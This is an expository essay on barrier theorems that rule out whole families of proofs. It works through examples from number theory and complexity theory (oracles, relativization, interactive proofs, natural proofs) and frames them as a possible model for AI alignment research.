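# Barrier results: theorems that rule out whole proof strategies, and whether AI alignment could have them

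## What a barrier result is

A barrier result is a theorem showing that no argument with a specified property can settle a specified problem. It leaves open whether the statement in question is true and whether another kind of argument could prove it. The best-known examples come from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. *Complexity Barriers as Independence* (Kolokolova, 2016) describes how these arose. Researchers failed to prove a statement, failed to prove its negation, and then looked for reasons, some of which turned out to be theorems.

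AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. They might want barrier results for systems whose work people can no longer reliably judge. Experiments on systems that people can still judge give only indirect evidence about these harder cases, while a barrier result could show in advance that a whole family of techniques fails there.

### The square root of two

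An ordered field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division (except by zero) and an ordering, all obeying the rules familiar from school. For example, a + b = b + a, multiplication distributes over addition, and the product of two positive numbers is positive. About a dozen axioms cover these rules. Suppose someone wants to prove from these axioms alone that x² = 2 has a solution.

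The axioms can't prove that some number squares to 2, because the rational numbers (the fractions) satisfy all of them. If a derivation existed, every line of it would be true of the fractions, including the last, so some fraction would square to 2. But no fraction does, because if p/q were such a fraction in lowest terms, then p² = 2q², so p² would be even, and therefore p would be even. Substituting p = 2r gives q² = 2r², so q would be even too, which contradicts p/q being in lowest terms.

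The axioms are strong enough to prove that x² = −1 has no solution, because every nonzero square is positive and −1 is negative. The fractions 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on have squares that get arbitrarily close to 2, but an argument that only produces better approximations cannot prove that x² = 2 has a solution.

One way to finish the proof is to add the completeness axiom, which states that every nonempty collection of numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. This axiom holds for the real numbers but not for the fractions. The positive numbers whose squares are below 2 form such a collection, so they have a least upper bound, and a short calculation shows that its square can be neither smaller nor larger than 2. The proof fails for the fractions because the same collection has no least upper bound among them.

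### The general form

Here the fractions are a countermodel, a modified setting in which every step of a certain kind of argument still holds but the desired conclusion is false. Most barrier results use a countermodel. Someone identifies a property that a family of arguments shares, then builds a setting where any argument with that property still works but the conclusion is false. If an argument in the family proved the conclusion, it would also prove it in that setting, where it is false, so no argument in the family can prove it.

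A single countermodel blocks proofs in one direction only. The fractions show that the ordered-field axioms do not prove that x² = 2 has a solution. Showing that the axioms do not prove the opposite requires a second model, such as the real numbers, which satisfy the same axioms and contain √2. Complexity theorists have had a pair of this kind since 1975 for the P versus NP problem, which asks, roughly, whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. The pair consists of two oracles, imagined subroutines that each answer membership questions about a fixed set in one step. P equals NP with one oracle but not with the other.

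A barrier matters more when it excludes a larger family of arguments, but it matters little if nobody would have tried them. The property that defines the family also has to be exact enough that a reader can tell whether a given proof has it. Some barriers have no countermodel in this sense. The natural-proofs barrier of 1994, for example, rests on a widely held but unproved assumption about cryptography, so its conclusion is only as secure as that assumption.

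### The Davenport–Heilbronn function

Number theory has a short example with a recent sequel. The Riemann zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

for complex numbers s with real part above 1, and it extends from there to the whole complex plane except the point s = 1. It also equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime number p. This is the Euler product, and through it the function carries information about the primes. Finally, zeta satisfies a functional equation, ζ(s) = χ(s)ζ(1 − s), where χ is an explicit factor. The equation makes the zeros with real part between 0 and 1 symmetric about the vertical line of real part ½, the critical line. The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 is the statement that all of those zeros lie on the line itself.

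With a symmetry like that, one might hope that the symmetry alone forces the zeros onto the line. It doesn't. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn constructed a series whose coefficients repeat with period five:

f(s) = 1 + t/2ˢ − t/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + 0/5ˢ + 1/6ˢ + …

For one value of t, about 0.284, this function satisfies a functional equation of the same shape, f(s) = X(s)f(1 − s). Ivić explains in *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis* that f has infinitely many zeros on the critical line, like zeta, but also infinitely many off it. One lies near 0.8085 + 85.6993i. In any vertical strip between the critical line and the line of real part 1, the number of zeros up to height T grows at least in proportion to T. Some zeros have real part above 1, where zeta has none because its Euler product cannot vanish there.

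So if every step in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis worked for any series with an equation of this shape, the proof would also establish a falsehood about f. A successful proof has to use something more. The obvious candidate is the Euler product, which f lacks because it is a combination of two functions that each have one, and adding them destroys the product. Conrey's *An example to keep in mind when studying L-functions* gives another series with a functional equation and no Euler product for which the hypothesis "badly fails", and *An Explicit Entire Function of Order One* (2026) records wide agreement that the Euler product is essential. This is still a judgement, because a countermodel proves that some ingredient is missing but doesn't show which of the differences between the two functions matters.

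The Davenport–Heilbronn function f rules out only arguments that use the general shape of zeta's equation and not its exact form. The equation for f differs from zeta's in that it contains a power of 5 and has a cosine where zeta's has a sine. Hans Hamburger proved in 1921 that, under mild conditions, zeta's exact equation, including its constants, determines the function up to a constant multiple.

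### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function whose coefficients repeat. He released it as code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written argument. The code has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines.

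With software of this kind, people only have to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that Alpöge's theorem matches the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he checked the theorems for both the original and the generalized hypothesis and found that they depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, which passed Rubinstein's checks a day later.

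After all this, there is little reason to doubt the result, but mathematicians do not yet have a complete proof that a person can read. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it as the least digested of three results released that day and called it an "(enormous) Lean-only proof". Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page working draft, reduces the original hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions and proves none of them outright, relying on the Lean code for the rest. On 29 November, Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, described the translation into ordinary mathematics and the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize as still to come.

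The outline of the proof fits the old barrier well. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the difficult part is an upper bound on certain sums over primes. An analytic argument then uses that bound to rule out zeros to the right of the critical line, and the functional equation is used only at the end, to rule out zeros to the left. The Euler product is what connects a function's zeros to sums over primes, so the difficult part has no counterpart for f.

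### Disproof, independence and failed attempts

Ivić counted the Davenport–Heilbronn function among the reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis. He argued that the influence of the Euler product might well not extend all the way to the critical line. His suspicion was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. The function gave correct information about which proofs could work, but it was a poor guide to whether the hypothesis was true. A disproof would have required a zero of zeta itself off the line, and a zero of the Davenport–Heilbronn function does not provide one.

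Independence results are more similar to barrier results. A statement is independent of a set of axioms when the axioms neither prove nor refute it. For example, the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms for mathematics. The square-root example is also an independence result, but its axioms are far weaker than the ones mathematicians ordinarily use, and adding completeness settles the question. Kolokolova explains that, for each of the three major barriers around P versus NP, logicians can likewise write down a restricted theory that captures nearly all the known techniques of the relevant kind and leaves the main questions independent. This doesn't show that those questions are independent of ZFC. Aaronson (2017) surveys all three barriers in *P ?= NP* and still thinks it reasonable to conjecture that P ≠ NP is both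 true and provable.

A barrier result rules out more than a failed attempt at a proof does. Riemann wrote that he had set aside the search for a proof of his hypothesis "after some fleeting vain attempts". Those attempts ruled out only themselves, and for all anyone could tell, a more patient effort along the same lines would have succeeded. A barrier also covers arguments that nobody has thought of yet. Kolokolova mentions a pessimistic reading of such theorems, that the questions are just intrinsically hard, and a more hopeful one, that eliminating a class of techniques helps people see where to search instead. The square root of two supports the hopeful reading, since anyone who compares the fractions with the real numbers will soon arrive at completeness, a property the fractions lack.

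### Fluids, machines and circuits

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of a fluid with viscosity, or internal friction. The regularity question is whether an incompressible fluid in three-dimensional space that starts out moving smoothly with finite energy will always keep moving smoothly, or whether its velocity can become unbounded in finite time, which is called blowup. Tao used a modified equation to show that a large class of arguments could not rule blowup out. Twelve years later, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a proof of blowup on the same day as the Riemann proof.

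P versus NP is about computation, and the usual model of a computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing proposed in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares and a control with finitely many states, which moves along the tape reading and writing symbols. To test whether 0110 is a palindrome, the machine can erase the first symbol, move to the far end, check that the last symbol matches, erase it, then go back and start again. On a string of n symbols this takes roughly n² steps. The details of the model matter little, and Aaronson notes that anyone who knows a programming language already knows something equivalent for these purposes.

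P is the class of yes/no problems that some Turing machine solves in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the length of the input. Recognizing palindromes is in P. NP is the class of problems for which a machine can check a yes-answer in polynomial time when given a suitable certificate. One example is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. If the list is 4, 9, 15, 22 and 28 and the target is 52, two additions confirm the certificate "9, 15, 28". Finding a certificate by trying every selection means up to 32 cases for five numbers and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred, and nobody knows a method that runs in polynomial time on all inputs. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem directly. Whether P equals NP is an open question. This addition problem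 is among the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for it would make the two classes equal.

A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of input bits. For example, the four-gate circuit (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) outputs 1 when exactly one of the bits x and y is 1. Since each circuit accepts inputs of a single length, solving a problem takes a sequence of circuits, one for every length. P/poly is the class of problems solvable by a sequence of circuits whose size grows at most polynomially with the input length. Deciding whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of ones is in P/poly, because chaining together n − 1 copies of the four-gate circuit does it with 4(n − 1) gates.

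No program has to generate the circuits in the sequence, so P/poly contains some problems that no Turing machine can solve. For example, if the answer depends only on the length of the input, the circuit for each length can output one fixed bit, even if no program can compute that bit. P/poly also contains all of P, because a circuit of polynomial size can simulate a polynomial-time machine step by step. A proof that some problem in NP needs circuits of more than polynomial size would therefore prove P ≠ NP. Results showing that a function needs circuits above a certain size are called circuit lower bounds.

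## Relativization, 1975–1992

In the early 1970s, diagonalization was complexity theorists' main method for proving that one class of problems is larger than another. It constructs a problem that every machine on some list gets wrong on at least one input. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that no argument can settle P versus NP if it still works when every machine is given the same oracle. The usual form of diagonalization is such an argument. Many theorists took this as a sign that such questions were out of reach. In December 1989, a proof that got past another barrier of the same kind began to circulate by e-mail.

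### Diagonalization

The standard example is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, it states that machines with more time can solve more problems. It implies that P is strictly smaller than EXP, the class of problems that a machine can solve in at most 2^q(n) steps for some polynomial q, where n is the input length.

The proof uses two facts about Turing machines. A machine has a finite table of instructions, so anyone can write it as a string of bits. And one universal machine can read any such string and carry out the instructions with only a modest loss of speed. The proof then builds a machine D. Given an input x of n bits, D reads x as the description of a machine M, simulates M on x for 2ⁿ steps, and gives the opposite of M's answer. If M hasn't finished by then, D answers no. D runs in exponential time, so the problem it solves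 is in EXP.

Suppose some polynomial-time machine M solved the same problem in at most n³ steps. Adding instructions that M never uses makes its description longer without changing its behavior, so M has descriptions as long as we like. At n = 10, n³ is 1,000 and 2ⁿ is 1,024, and after that the gap widens quickly. For a long enough description x, the simulation therefore finishes in time, even with the loss of speed. D then answers yes on x exactly when M answers no, which contradicts the assumption that they solve the same problem. The same argument works for any polynomial, so D's problem is not in P.

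The same argument doesn't work directly for NP. D can run longer than every polynomial-time machine because 2ⁿ eventually exceeds every polynomial. A machine that checks certificates for an NP problem must run within one fixed polynomial time bound, and some machines in P run longer than that.

### Adding an oracle

Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, gave each machine an extra tape and three special states. To consult an oracle for a set A, the machine writes a string on the extra tape, taking one step per symbol, and enters the query state. Its next state is "yes" if the string belongs to A and "no" otherwise. Pᴬ and NPᴬ are the versions of P and NP in which every machine has the oracle for A.

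Both facts behind the time hierarchy theorem still hold after this change. A machine with an oracle still has a finite table of instructions, because the oracle's answers are not part of the table. A universal machine with the same oracle can still simulate it by passing each question to the oracle. The machine D therefore works as before, and Pᴬ is smaller than EXPᴬ for every set A.

This makes the argument a relativizing proof, meaning it stays valid when every machine in it has the same oracle. In the 1994 survey *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow recalls that essentially all the techniques complexity theorists had in 1975 relativized.

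### An oracle that makes P equal NP

The first of the two oracles involves PSPACE, the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains NP, because a machine can try one certificate after another and reuse the same memory each time. A problem in PSPACE is PSPACE-complete if every other problem in PSPACE translates into it in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a formula with quantifiers is true, such as "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true", where x and y stand for true or false.

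Let A be the set of true formulas of this kind, and take any problem in NPᴬ. A polynomial-time checker with the oracle can check its certificates. A machine with polynomial memory and no oracle can run the same check on each certificate in turn, computing the answer to every oracle query itself, so the problem is in PSPACE. Every problem in PSPACE can be translated in polynomial time into a question about A, so a polynomial-time machine with the oracle can solve this one with a single query. Every problem in NPᴬ is therefore in Pᴬ, and the two classes are equal.

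### An oracle that separates them

The second oracle is a set B, and the problem is to decide, given a string of length n, whether B contains any string of that length. This problem is in NPᴮ for every B, because any such string serves as a certificate that one question to the oracle can confirm. Without a certificate, a machine seems to have to search through up to 2ⁿ strings. Baker and colleagues constructed a B for which no deterministic polynomial-time machine can solve the problem.

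The construction starts with B empty and goes through a list of all polynomial-time oracle machines, one per stage. If the next machine M takes at most n² steps on inputs of length n, the construction picks a length n that no earlier stage has touched and for which n² is less than 2ⁿ. Length 4 is too short, because M could query all 16 strings in its 16 steps. At length 5, M has 25 steps, so it can query at most 25 of the 32 strings, leaving at least seven unexamined.

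Now run M on the input 00000, with B as it stands so far. B has no strings of length 5 yet.

- If M answers yes, add nothing. B will never contain a string of length 5, so the right answer is no.
- If M answers no, add the first string of length 5 that M did not ask about. The right answer is now yes, but M's run is exactly the same as before, because the new string changes none of the replies M received.

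M is wrong in either case. The next stage uses only strings longer than 2⁵ = 32 symbols. M could not have queried any of these, because writing one down takes more than 25 steps, so later stages cannot make its answer correct. Once the construction has dealt with every machine on the list, no polynomial-time machine with oracle B solves the problem, and Pᴮ is smaller than NPᴮ.

Dewan points out in *On the hardness of proving circuit lower bounds* that this is itself a diagonal argument. It defeats every polynomial-time machine in turn, which D could not do within NP, because whoever builds B can choose the oracle after seeing what each machine does.

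### What the two oracles rule out

Any proof that P = NP must contain a step that fails when every machine has access to oracle B, and any proof that P ≠ NP must contain a step that fails when every machine has access to oracle A. The lecture notes *CISC 462 — Lecture 28* conclude that a successful proof can't treat the simulation of a machine as a black box and must establish something about what happens inside.

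The theorem still allows a proof to use diagonalization, as long as some other step does not relativize. Baker and colleagues wrote only that "it seems unlikely that ordinary diagonalization methods are adequate" for separating the two classes. They doubted equally that a general method could turn certificate-checking machines into fast ordinary ones. They thought that studying specific, natural problems was more promising than general constructions.

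Others drew stronger conclusions, and Fortnow recalls early speculation that P versus NP might be independent of the axioms of set theory, a view most researchers had dropped by the time of his survey. Meanwhile, theorists found pairs of conflicting oracles for one open question after another. *Relativization*, by Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues, quotes John Hopcroft's 1984 statement that no problem with two conflicting oracles had yet been solved, and that people generally took this as evidence that the solutions were "beyond the current state of mathematics".

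### Interactive proofs

The problem that broke this pattern came from cryptography and the theory of randomized computation. In the mid-1980s László Babai, and independently Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, proposed a broader notion of proof than a certificate. A verifier that runs in polynomial time and can flip coins exchanges messages with a prover that has unlimited computing power. If the right answer is yes, some prover must convince the verifier with probability at least 2/3. If the right answer is no, no prover may convince it with probability above 1/3. Repeating the exchange and taking the majority result can make the chance of error arbitrarily small. IP is the class of problems with such interactive proofs.

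*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) describes a standard example. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabeling the points of one produces the other. A relabeling is a short certificate that two graphs are isomorphic, but nobody knows a short certificate that they are not. The verifier can instead pick one of the two graphs in secret, shuffle its labels, and ask the prover which one it picked. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy gives no clue, so the prover has to guess. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

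This problem belongs to coNP, the class of problems whose no-answers have certificates that are quick to check. One of the hardest problems in coNP is deciding whether a logical formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. A satisfying assignment certifies a no-answer, but it is hard to see what would certify a yes-answer. Theorists generally believed that the hardest problems in coNP had no interactive proofs.

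In 1986 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle with which some problem in coNP has no interactive proof, and they conjectured that the same was true without an oracle. The argument that such oracles exist is similar to the one for B. The problem is to decide whether a set contains no strings of length n. Suppose the set contains none, and a prover convinces the verifier of this with probability above 2/3. If n = 20 and the verifier asks the oracle at most 400 questions in each run, then at least one of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20 comes up in no more than about one run in 2,600. Adding that string to the set changes the right answer to no, but the same prover still convinces the verifier almost as often as before, far above the permitted 1/3.

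Babai, in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, calls this kind of result an "emotional barrier" and gives dates for what followed. On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan announced by e-mail an interactive proof for a very hard counting problem, using several provers who cannot talk to each other. Fortnow and Sipser's oracle was known to rule out proofs with several provers too, so Nisan's method could not relativize. This suggested the same might be possible with one prover. On 13 December, Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan announced a single-prover version, which disproved Fortnow's own conjecture.

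### Arithmetization

*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) gives a protocol in which a prover states the permanent of a square table of numbers and a verifier checks it. The permanent is the sum, over all ways of picking one entry from each row and each column, of the product of the entries picked. Computing it is at least as hard as any problem in coNP. The verifier asks for the permanents of smaller tables that should add up to the stated value, then uses random numbers to merge the prover's answers into a claim about one smaller table. It repeats this until the table has one entry.

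Soon afterwards Babai and Fortnow, and Adi Shamir, found a simpler version that counts the satisfying assignments of a formula directly. It begins with arithmetization, which means replacing the formula by a polynomial that agrees with it on zeros and ones, so that the polynomial can also take other numbers as inputs. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then NOT x becomes 1 − x, and x AND y becomes the product xy. Since x OR y is the same as NOT (NOT x AND NOT y), it becomes

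1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) = x + y − xy.

This polynomial equals 0 when x and y are both 0 and equals 1 for the other three combinations, as OR does. But it also has a value at x = 5 and y = 3, where the logical formula has no meaning. Summing the polynomial over all combinations of zeros and ones gives the number of satisfying assignments, so a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when that sum is 0.

### The sumcheck protocol

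With n variables, the sum has 2ⁿ terms, too many for the verifier to add up. The sumcheck protocol lets a prover convince the verifier, in n rounds, that the total is right. For an example with two variables, let p(x, y) = x + y − xy and do all arithmetic modulo 11, replacing every result with its remainder on division by 11.

An honest prover claims that the sum is 3. In the first round the prover leaves x as an unknown, adds up over y, and sends the resulting polynomial:

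p(x, 0) + p(x, 1) = x + 1.

The verifier checks that the values of the polynomial x + 1 at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total, which they do, since 1 + 2 = 3. The verifier then picks a random number for x, say 5. The polynomial equals 6 there, so the prover now has to defend a smaller claim, that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) = 6.

In the second round the prover sends p(5, y), which is 5 − 4y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6 as required. The verifier picks a random y, say 3, and computes 5 − 4y = −7, which is 4 modulo 11. The verifier can check the remaining claim, that p(5, 3) = 4, alone by putting the numbers into x + y − xy. The result is 5 + 3 − 15 = −7, which is again 4 modulo 11, so the verifier accepts.

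If a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 2, sending the true polynomial x + 1 would expose the lie, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover has to send a different polynomial of the same degree or lower, perhaps the constant 1, since 1 + 1 = 2. This agrees with x + 1 only at x = 0. If the verifier again picks x = 5, the prover must now claim that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) = 1, although the true value is 6. So the prover needs another false polynomial, such as 5 + 2y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, which is 1 modulo 11. If the verifier then picks y = 3, this polynomial gives 11, which is 0 modulo 11, but the verifier calculates p(5, 3) = 4 and rejects.

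A dishonest prover escapes detection only if one of the verifier's random numbers is a point where a false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the chance is at most 1/11 in each round and at most 2/11 overall. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree in at most d points, so with n variables and a prime q the chance of escaping is at most nd/q. The prime must be larger than the number of possible assignments so that a nonzero count cannot become 0 modulo q. For a formula with more than a few variables, a prime of that size also makes the chance of error negligible.

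When the claimed sum is 0, this gives an interactive proof that a formula is unsatisfiable. Every problem in coNP translates into unsatisfiability, so all of coNP is in IP. Lund and colleagues noted that their result did not relativize and that, to their knowledge, it was the first to contradict a previously published oracle result.

### From counting to PSPACE

On 26 December 1989, thirteen days after that announcement, Shamir sent an e-mail with the subject line "IP=PSPACE". *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir 1992) states that the proofs a randomized, interactive verifier can check in polynomial time are exactly those that a machine can generate with polynomial memory.

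One half, that IP is contained in PSPACE, was already known. A machine with polynomial memory can compute the verifier's chance of accepting by going through every possible conversation between prover and verifier, taking the prover's best reply at each turn, and averaging over the verifier's coin flips. For the other half, Shamir needed an interactive proof for true formulas with quantifiers. In the arithmetized version, "there is a y" becomes a sum over y = 0 and y = 1, and "for every x" becomes a product over x = 0 and x = 1. The formula is true exactly when the final value is not zero.

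For example, "exactly one of x and y is true" becomes x + y − 2xy. Adding its values at y = 0 and y = 1 gives x + (1 − x) = 1, and multiplying over the two values of x gives 1, so "for every x there is a y" is true. Swapping the quantifiers means multiplying over x first, which gives y(1 − y). This is 0 at both y = 0 and y = 1, so the sum is 0 and "there is a y that works for every x" is false.

The second calculation also shows a difficulty, which is that each "for every" can double the degree. The multiplication there raised y from the first power to the second. After twenty such doublings a polynomial could have degree above a million, and for longer formulas the prover could not send its coefficients. Shamir rewrote the formula so that fresh copies replace the earlier variables after each "for every", and added the condition that each copy equals its original. This way no variable passes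 through more than two of the products, and the degree stays roughly proportional to the length of the formula. The protocol for counting then works with small changes.

### The step that fails with an oracle

To use any of this on an arbitrary problem, one first has to turn a machine's computation into a formula. This is possible because each step of a Turing machine depends only on its state and the few tape squares it is reading, so a list of local conditions describes the whole run. Hartmanis and colleagues call such a computation "coherent". An oracle removes this property, because the step after a query depends on the entire string the machine has written as its query. The formula then needs terms of the form A(x₁, …, x_k), meaning "the string x₁…x_k is in A".

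Arithmetization has no usable polynomial for such a term. In the example above, the verifier could compute p(5, 3) because addition and multiplication are defined for any numbers. An oracle is defined only on strings of zeros and ones, so it has no answer for (5, 3). Some polynomial agrees with the oracle on every string of k bits, but its value elsewhere can depend on all 2ᵏ of the oracle's answers, and the verifier has time to request only polynomially many. So the protocol fails at the end, when the verifier has to evaluate the polynomial without the prover's help. Fortnow's survey supports this explanation with a theorem that IP = PSPACE holds for oracles that also supply the values of such a polynomial, known as a low-degree extension.

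### The random oracle hypothesis

The new theorem also settled a separate debate about oracles. The oracle B is highly artificial, built only to make machines fail. In 1981 Charles Bennett and John Gill proposed to avoid such tricks by choosing the oracle at random, flipping a coin for each string to decide whether to include it. Nearly any statement about complexity classes holds with probability either 0 or 1 for a random oracle, and Bennett and Gill showed that P ≠ NP holds with probability 1. They conjectured that whatever holds with probability 1 for a random oracle also holds without an oracle, which became known as the random oracle hypothesis. If it had been true, their theorem would have settled P versus NP.

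Stuart Kurtz found counterexamples within a few years, but they gave the oracle to only some of the machines involved, and people did not find them convincing enough to abandon the idea. Chang and colleagues, working in two independent groups, found a much more natural counterexample. They proved that IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1 for a random oracle, even though Shamir had shown that they are equal without one.

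Their proof uses the question of whether a random set A contains an odd number of strings of length n. A machine with polynomial memory can query every string and track whether the count is odd or even. A verifier can make only polynomially many queries in each run, so for large n there is a string that it hardly ever queries. The possible oracles can be grouped into pairs that differ only in that string. The two oracles in a pair have opposite right answers, but the verifier's chance of accepting is nearly the same for both, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. At any large n, a given verifier is therefore right for at most two-thirds of all oracles, regardless of what they contain at shorter lengths. The chance that it is right at twenty widely spaced lengths is at most (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.0003, and the chance that it is right at every length is zero. There are only as many verifiers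 as there are whole numbers, so the chance that any of them succeeds is also zero.

Chang and colleagues also found that whether the hypothesis holds depends on small details of how a class is defined, since a class very similar to IP equals PSPACE with every oracle. Fortnow argued that nobody should have believed the hypothesis. A random set contains a lot of information, and one can design a problem around that information after choosing the set. Without an oracle, there is no such information to exploit.

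### The dispute over what oracles show

Everyone accepted Baker, Gill and Solovay's theorem, but researchers disagreed about what else one could conclude from a pair of conflicting oracles. Babai thought that the new results put the predictive value of oracle separations "seriously in question". Hartmanis and colleagues went further and argued that the barrier should have lost its authority much earlier. In 1977 Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant had proved that, for suitable bounds f(n), machines with f(n) units of memory can solve problems that machines with f(n) steps cannot. Hartmanis and colleagues constructed an oracle with which both kinds of machine can solve the same problems. Yet the 1977 proof uses little more than simulation and diagonalization, techniques that people assumed must relativize. The simulation saves memory by storing only parts of a computation and recomputing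 the rest when needed, and an oracle can prevent this from working.

They also complained that oracle results reveal less about complexity classes than about the machines used to define them. A PSPACE machine can make exponentially many oracle queries in one run, while a verifier can make only polynomially many, and the oracles that separate IP from PSPACE exploit this difference. The same objection applies to P and NP. Ronald Book, Timothy Long and Alan Selman considered machines for NP that may make only polynomially many queries across all their possible computations combined. Under that rule, an oracle separating P from NP would prove outright that P ≠ NP.

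Fortnow's survey accepts much of this but defends the usefulness of oracles. He argues that some results fail to relativize only because the machines lack proper access to the oracle. Defining that access is especially awkward for memory-bounded machines. For example, whether the tape for questions counts towards the memory limit changes which theorems relativize. He regards the interactive-proof results as a real exception, but notes that hundreds of other results since 1975 had relativized. He also thinks oracles helped researchers decide what to work on. For example, Richard Beigel, Nick Reingold and Daniel Spielman concentrated on a question about the randomized class PP largely because nobody had found an oracle relative to which the answer they hoped for was false. They found a relativizing proof.

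Fortnow seems to be right about proof techniques, but his critics were right about prediction, since his oracle with Sipser misled people about what was true, much as the Davenport–Heilbronn function had. Crossing the relativization barrier did not quickly lead to a resolution of P versus NP. *We Still Can't Beat Relativization* (2016), a blog post by Fortnow, claims that there had been no new non-relativizing techniques for 25 years, and that later non-relativizing results used the earlier ones. Commenters objected that Ryan Williams's lower bound for a restricted class of circuits does not relativize either, and one added that every known algorithm for satisfiability that beats exhaustive search is non-relativizing. The objection is reasonable, since Williams's method relies on such algorithms as well as on older results.

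Some researchers responded to the 1975 theorem by studying circuits instead of machines. Oracles can affect circuits too. Dewan cites a 1985 result by Christopher Wilson, who constructed an oracle with which every problem in NP has circuits of linear size, if the circuits can include gates that consult the oracle. But researchers hoped to use the visible structure of circuits in proofs that would not relativize. During the 1980s they proved lower bounds for several restricted kinds of circuit by analyzing how the gates combine.

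## Natural proofs, 1994

By the early 1990s, researchers had proved several strong lower bounds on circuits, but progress had stalled. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich offered an explanation. Nearly all the successful proofs worked in the same general way, which they called natural, and they showed that no natural proof can place a problem outside P/poly if sufficiently strong ciphers exist. Most cryptographers believe that such ciphers exist, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms that seemed relevant to the question.

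### Parity and clique

In the early 1980s Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved that parity, the question of whether a string has an odd number of ones, is not in AC⁰. AC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with polynomially many gates. An AND or OR gate in these circuits may take any number of inputs, but no path from input to output passes through more than a fixed number of gates, however long the input is. The chain of four-gate circuits that computes parity does not contradict this result, because its depth grows with n.

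Their argument fixes most of the input bits at random and leaves the rest free. An AND gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 0, which settles its output, and a gate with few inputs now depends on very few free bits. One can then rewrite the two layers nearest the input, turning ORs of ANDs into ANDs of ORs. The second layer then merges with the third, which reduces the depth by one. After a fixed number of rounds, the circuit computes a constant even though some bits are still free. Parity can't become constant while any bit is free, because flipping that bit changes the answer.

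The clique problem is to decide whether a graph contains a clique of size k, meaning k points with a line between every two of them. It is among the hardest problems in NP. Adding lines to a graph never destroys a clique, so AND and OR gates alone are enough to solve the problem. In 1985 Razborov proved that circuits without NOT gates need more than polynomial size to solve it.

These results raised hopes of proving P ≠ NP, since it would be enough to prove that clique is outside P/poly. That would have followed if NOT gates reduced circuit size by at most a polynomial factor on problems like clique. But Razborov showed the same year that they can reduce it by more. Deciding whether all the points of a graph can be paired off along its lines is a problem in P, so polynomial-size circuits can solve it, but circuits without NOT gates need more than polynomial size.

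Constant-depth circuits looked more promising because researchers could strengthen them a little at a time. In 1987, Razborov and Roman Smolensky showed that these circuits still could not compute parity when given extra gates that test whether the number of ones among their inputs is divisible by 3. The method failed for gates that test divisibility by 6, and progress stopped there.

### The three conditions

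A function of n bits has a truth table, the list of its outputs on all 2ⁿ inputs. Parity on two bits has the table 0110. A circuit lower bound usually singles out some property of truth tables, shows that functions with small circuits lack it, and shows that the function of interest has it. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, give Razborov and Rudich's conditions on such a property as follows:

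- Constructivity: given the truth table, an algorithm can test for the property in 2^O(n) steps, meaning at most 2^(cn) for some constant c. If N = 2ⁿ is the length of the table, this is polynomial in N.
- Largeness: at least one in every 2ⁿ functions of n bits has the property.
- Usefulness: no function with the property has circuits of polynomial size.

A natural proof is a circuit lower bound that rests on a property of this kind.

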